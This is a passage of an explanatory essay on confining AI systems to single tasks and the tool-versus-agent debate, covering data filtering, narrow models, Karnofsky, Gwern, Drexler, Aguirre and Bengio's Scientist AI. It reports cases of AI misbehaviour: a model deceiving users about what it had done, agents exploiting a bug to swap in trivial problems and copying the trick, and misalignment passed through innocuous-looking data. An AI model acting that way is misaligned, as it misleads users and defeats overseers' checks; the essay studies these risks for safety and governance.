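O'Brien and colleagues studied knowledge closer to a real threat by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed any document with two or more terms from a list, or 8% to 9% of the documents. The models kept their general abilities and resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of biological text. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

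O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that someone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get. The research dataset they used contains fairly harmless text, yet it and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering fails more easily when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, so a search tool could restore much of what the filter had removed. Adding circuit breaking made such answers less likely, but none of the tested defences withstood retraining combined with supplied text. The researchers note that the danger from supplied text may be limited, because a person who can find the text can also read it.

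The method also suits some abilities better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. This is a serious limitation for use-based categories. Knowledge of dangerous viruses comes from identifiable documents, but ranking job applicants relies on reading, comparing and judging. A developer could not filter out those skills and still have a good homework helper.

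Both experiments removed one subject from a general model and left it able to do many other things. Filtering can support the claim that a model lacks specific knowledge, but it doesn't limit a general model to a single use.

### Training a separate small model

The most thorough way to confine a system to one task is to build it without other abilities. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, investigated why this can be difficult. They gave small neural networks strings of ones and zeros, and each network had to output whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. Four simple tasks used four positions each, and a combined task used all 16.

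Of 40 networks trained only on the combined task, none had learned it after two billion examples. Of 40 that were also trained on the simple tasks, 27 learned it. The simple answers make the combined one much easier to find, because the total is odd exactly when an odd number of the four groups are odd. A network trained only on the combined task has to learn the whole pattern at once.

A similar effect may explain why the best coding models also know about history and cooking. Writing a useful program can require understanding a customer's request, and a model may learn to do that from text unrelated to code. However, Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and say it is unclear how strong the effect is in real work.

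Another option is to prune a general model, which means deleting the parts that the task does not need. In the small networks that Michaud and colleagues studied, different skills often shared the same neurons. After the researchers had deleted as much as they could without losing one skill, they could often recover some of another with a little training. They solved this problem in these networks by adding a training step that concentrated the wanted skill in fewer neurons.

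They then pruned a billion-parameter language model to specialise it in Python code. Pruning followed by more training took less data than training a small model from scratch or on a larger model's outputs. But deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model had no separate Python section to keep. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test whether the pruned model had lost its other skills, so the experiment doesn't show that pruning confined it to Python.

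Training a small model on a general model's outputs brings a different risk, that the small model will pick up the general model's faults. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that was fine-tuned on insecure code, became misaligned, and was then used to generate sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those sequences also became misaligned, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Checking the training examples may therefore not be enough if the model that produced them has faults.

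Michaud and colleagues leave open how closely narrow versions of today's models can match the originals. If a general model's ability consists of many separate skills, developers should in principle be able to extract the ones they need. But if it comes from a single general method of reasoning, an equally strong narrow model may be very hard to build.

### Where narrow models still win

Michaud and colleagues' claim that the most competent AI systems in any particular domain are general fits their examples of coding and mathematics, but it is too broad. AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day ones. DeepMind published the model in *Nature* in August 2026, and the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. Michaud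 and colleagues themselves mention self-driving cars, which do not need to learn from a broad collection of text.

Rathi and Radford needed a narrow model for their own experiment, to find medical words in the training text. They compared a general language classifier with 395 million parameters to a 224-million-parameter classifier they had built for the task and trained partly on medical papers. The specialised classifier scored 0.894 and the general one 0.812, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed words and false alarms. The specialised classifier also took less compute to run, which matters when a developer has to check an entire training set.

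Narrow models suit tasks with a fixed kind of input, a fixed kind of output and plenty of suitable data, such as hurricane forecasting, which doesn't involve interpreting unexpected requests. An AI assistant for recruiters has to interpret CVs from any occupation and questions in any wording, so it benefits from much of the broad training of a general model. Narrow models are therefore likely to remain in use mainly for scientific prediction, machine control and high-volume sorting, while most conversational products will use general models.

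### Narrow models can still be dangerous

A model with only one use can still cause serious harm through that use. For example, Qureshi and colleagues think ESM3, a protein-design model, could help with a biological attack. A general chatbot trained without the relevant biology might be less dangerous in that respect, despite having thousands of uses.

There are still good safety reasons to prefer narrow systems. Michaud and colleagues suggest that such systems may have fewer dangerous abilities and may be easier to understand and verify. They also argue that acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills, which a narrow system lacks. But these advantages only reduce the number of ways a system can go wrong, and how much damage it can do depends on the task it can still perform.

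### What a provider could certify

A certificate of confinement could describe the product's behaviour, the model's knowledge or the kinds of input and output it can handle. The evidence supports different statements for each method:

| Method | What a provider could truthfully certify | What it could not certify |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and filters | The product declined a stated share of off-topic requests in a named test | The product cannot do other work |
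| Fine-tuning on one task | The same, and broad tests found no new harmful behaviour | The model has lost its other skills |
| Unlearning | The product did not reveal the knowledge in stated tests | The knowledge is gone and will not return after retraining |
| Filtered training data | The model did badly on the subject and resisted a stated amount of retraining | The model cannot use information that someone supplies |
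| Separate narrow model | The model accepts and produces only certain kinds of data | The model is safe |

An outsider can check some claims that a model is confined to one task much more easily than others. Anyone with access to a product can repeat a test of its refusals, and an engineer can see that a weather model takes in weather data and produces forecasts. But checking a claim about filtered training data requires the developer's records or a serious attempt to retrain the model.

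Test results also apply only to the version tested. If a provider replaces the model inside its homework helper, the old refusal rate is weak evidence of how the new product will behave, even if the instructions stay the same. The certificate would have to list the model version, the instructions and any search tools, and the provider would need to repeat the tests whenever it changed any of them.

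The maker of a homework helper built on a general model could therefore not truthfully certify that the product cannot be used for hiring, but it could certify that a particular version declined, say, 98% of 5,000 varied requests to rank job applicants. A school or regulator would learn more from that than from a sentence in the terms of service forbidding such use. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, that sentence is enough if the rest of the company's material is consistent with it.

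## What separates a tool from an agent

A homework helper writes text for a student to read, and the text has no further effect unless somebody acts on it. Safety researchers have long used that limit to distinguish tool AI from agents. The distinction depends on what a system is allowed to do, not on which subjects it covers, so in principle it could hold even for a general model that can discuss anything.

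### Google Maps as the model of a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which worked on making very advanced AI safe. He objected that its researchers assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability or more, would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of the critique, uses Google Maps as an example of the alternative, a tool. The program scores several routes for distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting or ignore it.

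In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then reports that action to the user, along with its likely results and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that in nearly all software, programmers could separate the calculation from what follows, and so could choose to write the version that reports. He concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

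Karnofsky also saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its users deliberately. Google Maps may misread a request and rank the wrong route first, but it has no overall goal that misleading a driver would advance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that reporting is harder than it sounds. A chess computer can tell a player to move a pawn or lose, but its full reason is a search through billions of positions. It has to pick a short explanation by some standard that a programmer gives it. If the standard is how pleased the user will be, the program may choose a comforting explanation over a true one. Under any standard based on the user's reaction, the program chooses words for their effect on a person, which is close to taking an action. Yudkowsky also denied that software normally waits for permission, citing cars that apply stability control and factory robots that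 move without human approval.

His objection matters most for advice that nobody can check. A driver learns within the hour whether a route was good, but a doctor can't tell by looking at a DNA sequence whether it will produce a protein that cures cancer.

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues against relying on tools. If a company asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the company's resources, those resources include the AI itself. For almost any goal, the best plan may be to let the AI pursue it directly, and the smarter the AI, the better that plan becomes. A plan could also have the same result indirectly, by leading people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

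The argument applies only to a tool that searches over every kind of plan, including plans for its own use, whereas Google Maps searches only over roads. People also didn't need a tool to suggest turning it into an agent. A reader of Armstrong's post better described what companies went on to do, asking how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

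### Gwern's economic claim

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the essayist Gwern, makes two claims that are easy to confuse: that agents are worth more money than tools, and that acting makes a system more capable.

The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. Suppose an AI takes 50 minutes to prepare a report and a person takes 5 minutes to check it, so checking takes 9% of the total time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 10 minutes and checking accounts for half of it. Further increases in the AI's speed can then at most double the speed of the whole job, unless the firm also shortens or drops the check.

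The person may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because the human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Customers also usually want a result more than advice about it, as when someone who asks for directions would often rather be taken there.

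Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the shift to agents. Speed also matters much less in some jobs than in others. A trading firm that waits for human approval loses the trade, but taking a minute to have a pharmacist check a prescription does little harm to the patient, who could die from a wrong dose.

### Gwern's claim about capability

Gwern's other argument, in its short form, is that an agent that chooses not to act is simply a tool, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. In the longer form, Gwern lists choices a system can make to improve its learning and reasoning, such as which parts of an input to examine, how long to think, which examples to learn from and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that checks its results as they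 arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need.

Some later evidence supports this. In *Generative to Agentic AI*, Schneider (2025) reports that raising a model's reasoning effort from none to high improved its performance by more than 35% on ARC, a set of puzzles that most people find easy. The extra reasoning helped only slightly on a broad multiple-choice exam.

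But Gwern uses "action" very broadly. A model that does more computation, or examines part of a picture more closely, hasn't affected the outside world. If it then displays an answer and stops, it is still a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Gwern's argument is more relevant to Karnofsky's proposal when the useful actions are external, such as running a program to test it. Even there, Karnofsky allowed that a tool might have a fixed set of safe actions for collecting data. Gwern's argument is therefore a good reason to let a model search and run tests, but a much weaker reason to let it spend money or send email unsupervised.

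### Four meanings of "agent"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word itself. People call a system an agent because it can act on its surroundings, because it has goals of its own, because it takes steps without approval, or because it can carry out long tasks. These properties often occur separately:

| System | What it can do | Where its goal comes from | Approval | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
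| Google Maps | Display a route | The driver's destination | The driver carries out every step | One request |
| Thermostat | Switch the heating | The owner's setting | None | Seconds, repeated for years |
| Trading program | Buy and sell shares | The firm | None | A fraction of a second |
| Self-driving car | Steer and brake | The passenger's destination | None during the trip | One trip |
| Coding model in a sealed test | Edit and run files that nobody uses | The tester | None during the test | Hours of human work |

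A system without permission to do anything can still have large effects through people who routinely follow its advice. Gwern points out that thousands of drivers follow the routes Google Maps displays, and together they change the traffic. Access to actions may seem like the easiest property to check, since a company can list a system's permissions, but that list doesn't capture these indirect effects.

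*What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* starts from the idea that an agent pursues its own goals and a tool pursues someone else's, then examines what that could mean for software. A programmer who gives an "agent" a goal and a user who orders a "tool" to reach the same goal may run identical programs. The definition identifies who chose the goal, which may matter for blame, but it doesn't predict what the program will do.

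The standard measure of task length is now the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, not how long a system can be left alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

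### The same weights in a chat window and in a scaffold

OpenAI sells agents called Dots through ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a user who bought a television a few weeks earlier. The Dot finds that the television's price has dropped by $300, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

In an ordinary chat window, the user would have to notice the lower price, paste in the store's policy and ask whether it applied. The model would draft a request, and the user would send it. In a simplified scaffold, the same model could do the job like this:

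1. A timer starts the program, which sends the model the user's instructions, recent receipts and a list of available tools.
2. The model writes a line of text asking for a price search. The scaffold recognises the line as a command, runs the search and adds the result to the text.
3. The model asks for the store's policy in the same way, reads it and writes a refund request.
4. The scaffold recognises that this command involves money, shows it to the user and waits. If the user approves, the scaffold submits the request.

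The weights are identical in both cases, and the model produces only text. The scaffold turns some of that text into actions. If a developer deletes the check in step 4, the scaffold sends the request in response to the same text without anyone's approval.

Dots reuse a model in this way. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), they launched with GPT-6 Astra. Schneider describes the same model answering prompts in ChatGPT. METR likewise tests models inside a scaffold.

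Karnofsky's separation between calculating an action and carrying it out therefore exists in current systems, but if a small piece of code can turn an agent into a tool, removing that code turns the tool back into an agent. "Tool" can describe a system with known permissions, but not a set of weights that anyone may download and put in a different scaffold.

So agency depends on the model, the system around it and the deployment. The system determines which actions are available and when to ask for approval. Approval also depends on the deployment, because a user who approves everything without reading it provides no check. The skill to complete a long task comes mostly from the model, although a poor scaffold can keep the model from using it. Goals come mainly from instructions, but training also gives a model tendencies that it carries into every product. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI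 scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done.

That deception counts against Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be honest, because it occurred in what the model reported to people, and reporting is the one thing a tool has to do. Even if a company took away all of a model's permissions, the model could still mislead the people it advises.

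### What training on long tasks adds

A scaffold can keep any model running for hours, but early models got little done in that time because their errors accumulated. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then:

pⁿ

If a model's success rate on each step is p = 0.99, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At p = 0.999, that rises to about 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times longer, so a modest improvement in reliability can look like a sudden gain in agency.

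Real agents are not quite so fragile, because they can notice a mistake and go back. Reinforcement learning can teach them to do this. The model attempts whole tasks, an automatic check scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, credits this method with gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers find the method harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

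People disagree about how much of an agent's ability comes from this training. One critic of Gwern's essay argues that most of it comes from learning to predict, and that agency adds only a little. The critic says developers used 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 to teach it to predict text, and that a light adapter then turned the predictor into a useful chatbot. The critic accepts that companies will build agents, but expects their intelligence to come mostly from large models trained on fixed data.

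The estimate is for a model from 2022, and developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) links this to faster progress and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, saw a smaller effect. The doubling time for time horizons had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, but large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced a very large jump. Neither comparison separates the effect of the training method from the effects of other changes developers made in the same period.

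The computation used for a layer of training is also a poor measure of how much that layer matters. Training GPT-4o on 6,000 flawed programming answers, a tiny addition to its earlier training, made it hostile on unrelated subjects. The critic may be right that most of an agent's knowledge comes from prediction, but the thin layer still determines whether the agent finishes the job, reports honestly and stops when told to.

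### Levels and profiles

Several researchers have replaced the two classes with grades. Schneider reproduces a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Performs a narrow task that developers trained it for |
| 1 | Handles simple tasks on direct instruction |
| 2 | Manages tasks of several steps while a person oversees and intervenes |
| 3 | Achieves complex goals with occasional guidance |
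| 4 | Makes decisions independently |

He places generative AI at level 1 and agents at levels 2 to 4. But a Dot doesn't fit a single level. It can watch for a lower price by itself, which resembles level 3, but it must wait for approval before asking for the refund, which resembles level 2. Levels are more informative when a company assigns one to each permission instead of to the whole product.

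Feng and colleagues proposed in 2025 to define an AI agent's level of autonomy by the user's role. The user is an operator at the lowest level, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and, at the highest level, an observer. Under this definition, the designer can choose a system's autonomy separately from the model's skill. An inspector could check much of it by looking at which commands the software around the model holds for approval, but couldn't check this way whether users read what they approve.

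A single scale still leaves out how much damage a system could do. Also in 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggested describing agents by four properties: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. A self-driving taxi would score high on autonomy and efficacy but low on generality, and a chatbot without tools would have nearly the opposite profile. The word "agent" fits the taxi better, but doesn't show that its risks are mostly physical and confined to the road.

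Profiles suit general models better than a single grade does, because a company can change one property without changing the others. Connecting a chatbot to a bank account raises its efficacy, even if its skill and generality stay the same. Goal complexity is the hardest of the four properties for an outsider to measure, since a short instruction such as "grow my business" can require many varied subtasks.

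### The 2012 prediction in 2026

When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it fit Karnofsky's default picture fairly well, because it answered questions and people decided what to do with the answers. By 2023, some readers of the old debate credited him with partly foreseeing such systems but thought Gwern was winning, because developers were already rushing to turn them into agents.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. A year later, Cotra (2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were still improving rapidly and that their abilities were getting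 harder to measure.

METR calculates a model's horizon by recording how long skilled people take to complete each task and fitting a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. It is not a sharp limit. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

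The exact figures are uncertain. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR's tests then included few very long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

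METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times the horizon that OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times the horizon that Google saw. An agent that can finish a day's programming may still need a person to decide whether the program is worth writing. In METR's newer tests of judgement, according to Newsroom America, models designed evaluations for METR's staff to use, and the staff found none of them useful.

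Companies have sold agents to the public anyway. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company as saying Muse can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for its user. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), but the number of accounts doesn't show how much people delegate to Muse.

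OpenAI introduced Dots three weeks after Muse and extended them to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. A user can give a Dot a standing assignment and close the app (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). In one journalist's test, described by Newsroom America, a Dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions, and helped complete an insurance form after finding the lease and researching city websites. Karnofsky's default has clearly not held for the most capable general systems, and Gwern predicted the market well in the economic half of his argument.

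### What the tool side got right

Karnofsky was right that advanced AI need not have a single built-in goal that governs everything it does. ChatGPT could draft a letter or explain a poem without pursuing some larger aim. It also followed ordinary instructions with more common sense than many people in the earlier debate had expected of a powerful system.

He was also right that designers can separate a plan from its execution, and companies do so where mistakes are expensive. Dots wait for approval before they buy something or request a refund. Gwern's reasoning about speed explains the pressure to remove such checks, but a person who shops once a week loses little time by confirming a purchase. The checks are more likely to disappear from small, frequent actions, such as answering routine e-mail, where users soon tire of being asked.

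Many people also still use AI as a tool. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health alone, over twenty times the number of Muse accounts in October. Most of these people presumably want an answer, not an agent that books the appointment. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use DeepMind's predictions but still issue the warnings themselves.

Karnofsky's distinction remains useful for describing a particular system at a particular time. Knowing that a recruiter's assistant can read applications but can't send rejections tells an auditor something that the word "recruitment" doesn't. The auditor would have to check again whenever the employer changed the permissions, and would still need to ask whether the recruiter ever overrules the assistant's ranking, because if she never does, the assistant is in effect choosing the candidates.

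## Proposals to build tool AI instead of autonomous general AI

A company can turn a model that only answers questions into an agent by writing software around it. Anyone who proposes building tools instead of dangerous agents therefore has to explain how to tell the two apart and what would keep people from building the agents. Three proposals do so in detail. Eric Drexler would divide work among many AI services with limited tasks. Anthony Aguirre would keep companies from building systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would train an AI that only estimates how likely statements are to be true.

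### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the common picture of advanced AI as a single, self-improving agent that can do everything. Companies already offered AI as separate services, such as translation and speech recognition. Drexler argued that a growing collection of services could eventually cover every task people want done, including developing new services.

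Drexler distinguishes AI services from the systems that concern him, which pursue open-ended goals in the world, such as making as much money as possible, or keep redesigning themselves. He counts stable agents with limited tasks, such as programs that drive cars, among the services. The distinction doesn't depend on how much knowledge a system has. A translation service might have as much knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology as any expert, because that knowledge helps it translate, but it would still take in one text, return another and stop.

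Drexler's main example is engineering design. One component talks with a customer about what she wants, another turns that into technical specifications, and others generate, simulate and score candidate designs. People then decide what to build. No component has the task of getting a design built or of improving itself.

Drexler also addressed the worry that AI systems can act on people by advising them. Suppose plan A would bring a client a benefit of 10, but she has only a 30% chance of accepting it. Plan B would bring 6, and she has an 80% chance of accepting it. A system trained to produce results would either recommend B, which has the higher expected benefit (0.8 × 6 = 4.8, compared with 0.3 × 10 = 3), or learn to talk her into A. A system trained on how well each plan works *if she adopts it* would rank A higher, and persuading her would not improve its score. Developers can choose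 that training objective, but Drexler expected competition to reward systems whose advice people like, even when the advice is bad.

An inspector could check much of this design without understanding how any network works internally. Drexler lists features that developers set from outside, including how they build a component, how much computation it gets, what it can communicate with and whether it can change. But he concedes there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents. People can combine services into an agent, and one might also emerge unintentionally from their interactions.

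*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes an experiment in which interacting agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others quickly copied the trick. Several agents reported the cheating to the conference's organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Drexler's simplest components are fixed functions, which can't learn a trick from one another. A system of connected, adaptable agents lacks that protection, even if a company markets it as a set of services.

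Drexler expected broad ability to come from coordinating systems that were each more specialised. Leading companies have instead put one general model behind many products. They can still sell bounded services, but the bounds now consist largely of instructions, permissions and scaffolds. These are much easier to change than a network that learned only what its service requires.

### Aguirre's three properties

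In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2025) argues that autonomy, generality and intelligence are dangerous together, and uses the letters of "AGI" to stand for them. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks. Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Most systems that fall short of that can be "Tool AI", provided people can control them.

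| High in | Examples | Aguirre's view |
|---|---|---|
| One property | A program that bids in auctions; a small language model; AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Least problematic |
| Two properties | A highly capable general model that only answers questions | Useful, but needs major efforts to manage |
| All three | Full AGI and superintelligence | Humanity should not build them unless it learns to do so safely |

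*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, also allows composite systems that are general and highly capable as a whole, if no component comes close to AGI and people keep strict control. People must make the important decisions, and the system's makers must guarantee limits on what it can do wherever it acts by itself.

A guarantee here means a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The maker of an automated laboratory might state that its software has less than one chance in a million per year of ordering a chemical outside an approved list, and publish the evidence. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will supply such evidence, for example a proof that a person can shut a program down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, but large neural networks are far beyond current methods. Even a proof that the off switch works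 would not show that anyone will realise in time that they should use it.

Aguirre would support the scheme with four measures:

- **Accounting:** companies would measure and report the computation they use to train and run models, and authorities would verify the figures.
- **Caps:** governments would set hard limits on computation for training, to restrict how powerful models become, and for operation, to restrict how fast they work. Security features in AI chips would help enforce both.
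- **Liability:** developers of systems high in all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody proves negligence. Developers of more limited and controllable systems would get a safe harbour from it.
- **Tiers:** developers of the most capable and dangerous systems would have to provide extensive guarantees before development and deployment. Weaker or more specialised systems would get lighter oversight.

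Computation is easier to check than autonomy, generality or intelligence, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. The other three come in degrees, so a regulator would need a test and a threshold for each. Measuring computation can't replace the test for autonomy, because the same training run can produce a model for both a question-answering service and an agent.

### An AI that only estimates probabilities

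Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, base their proposal, which they call Scientist AI, on three "pillars" of agency:

- **Affordances** are the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has almost none, however intelligent they are.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program prefers winning to losing.
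- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that an AI system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act on the world) to pose the dangers it describes, so removing any one of them would prevent most ways of losing control. The paper proposes constraining both affordances and goal-directedness, because agency comes in degrees and one safeguard might fail. It leaves intelligence unrestricted, since a system that understands little would be of little use to scientists.

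Goal-directedness depends on training as well as on use. According to the paper, a language model trained only to predict text has no goals, but companies usually give it some by training it to follow instructions and please its users. Scientist AI would skip that training. It would also handle its data differently. An ordinary text predictor learns what people tend to say, including when they are lying, whereas Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence that someone wrote it and estimate separately whether it is true.

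Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would propose theories that explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | X, data)

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and an experiment has a 2% chance of causing harm under one and 40% under the other. Scientist AI should report 21%, the average. A system that used only the more reassuring theory would report 2%, and a laboratory might go ahead with a dangerous experiment.

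### How agency could return

Bengio and colleagues describe several ways such a system could still become an agent or behave like one. In the simplest, a user repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, has software carry out each answer, and includes the results in the next question. The system is designed to keep no memory between questions, but the user's software would supply it.

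Publishing a prediction can also change the outcome. An election forecast might discourage one side's voters and cause the loss it predicted. If several forecasts would each come true once published, a system that chooses among them is in effect choosing the winner. The proposed remedy is to ask the system how likely an outcome would be if nobody saw its answer. A second copy of the system could then estimate whether publishing the answer would do harm.

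Contradictory questions could also let a system's hidden preferences determine its answers. The probability of Y given X is P(X and Y) / P(X), which is undefined if X is impossible, so any answer would satisfy the training objective. The safeguard is to reject questions whose assumptions are impossible or extremely unlikely.

Finally, a theory in the world model might contain a hidden agenda as well as an explanation of the data. The training method favours short theories, so each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting probability, and ten bits of hidden instructions would divide it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This argument is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because it depends on the assumption that an agenda always adds length. The paper says that this threat needs more research.

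### What Bengio and Aguirre have published since

In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turned part of the plan into a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their central requirement is that training never reward the Predictor, the part that estimates probabilities, for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning aimed at outcomes in the world. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and they argue that few possible networks do this and that nothing in training favours those that do.

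The design also includes a guardrail that compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. It measures each risk in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm, and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by more than a threshold that someone has to choose. For example, if the probability of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. The guardrail would block the answer if the threshold were 2 but release it if the threshold were 3.

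The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest errors caused by too little data or computation. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the available evidence, so a hazard missing from the data could go unnoticed. The design needs software that separates facts from people's claims, and the paper specifies what that software must achieve but provides no finished algorithm for it. The paper gives a more exact safety argument for the design but doesn't yet show that the design can compete with leading models.

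Aguirre's later work has focused on the danger of agents. In the subtitle of his essay *Control Inversion*, which Keep the Future Human advertises on its *Executive summary* page, he says that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

### One research model under all three proposals

Suppose a drug company has a strong general model that answers chemists' questions. At first, a chemist reads its suggestions and decides which experiments to run. Then, without changing the model's weights, the company writes a program that sends the model's highest-ranked suggestion to a robotic laboratory, adds the result to the next question, and repeats this all night.

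| | A chemist reads the answers | Software carries them out | What an inspector would examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | A bounded service | Still a bounded service if the task, budget and running time are limited | The limits, and whether the system can change them |
| Aguirre | A tool high in generality and intelligence | Possibly high in all three, unless people keep strict control | Decisions made without a person, and the evidence for any guarantee |
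| Bengio and colleagues | Non-agentic only if the company trained it as they propose | The Predictor is unchanged, but the whole system is now an agent | Training records, the added software and its guardrail |

Under Drexler's scheme, the laboratory would change category late, if at all. Testing 200 compounds for toxicity is a bounded job, even when software runs every test, whereas continually finding profitable drugs is much closer to the open-ended goals he worries about. The company could move from one to the other by repeatedly renewing a bounded job, and no single renewal would appear to turn a service into a dangerous agent.

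Aguirre's scheme responds directly to the new software because the software adds autonomy. The scheme is harder to apply if the company keeps a chemist on duty to approve each experiment. If she approves 400 suggestions a night without reading them, the system has a human in the loop in little more than name. Aguirre's demand that people be "deeply and centrally involved" would exclude this arrangement, but an inspector would have to study how she works, since they couldn't detect the problem from the software's permissions alone.

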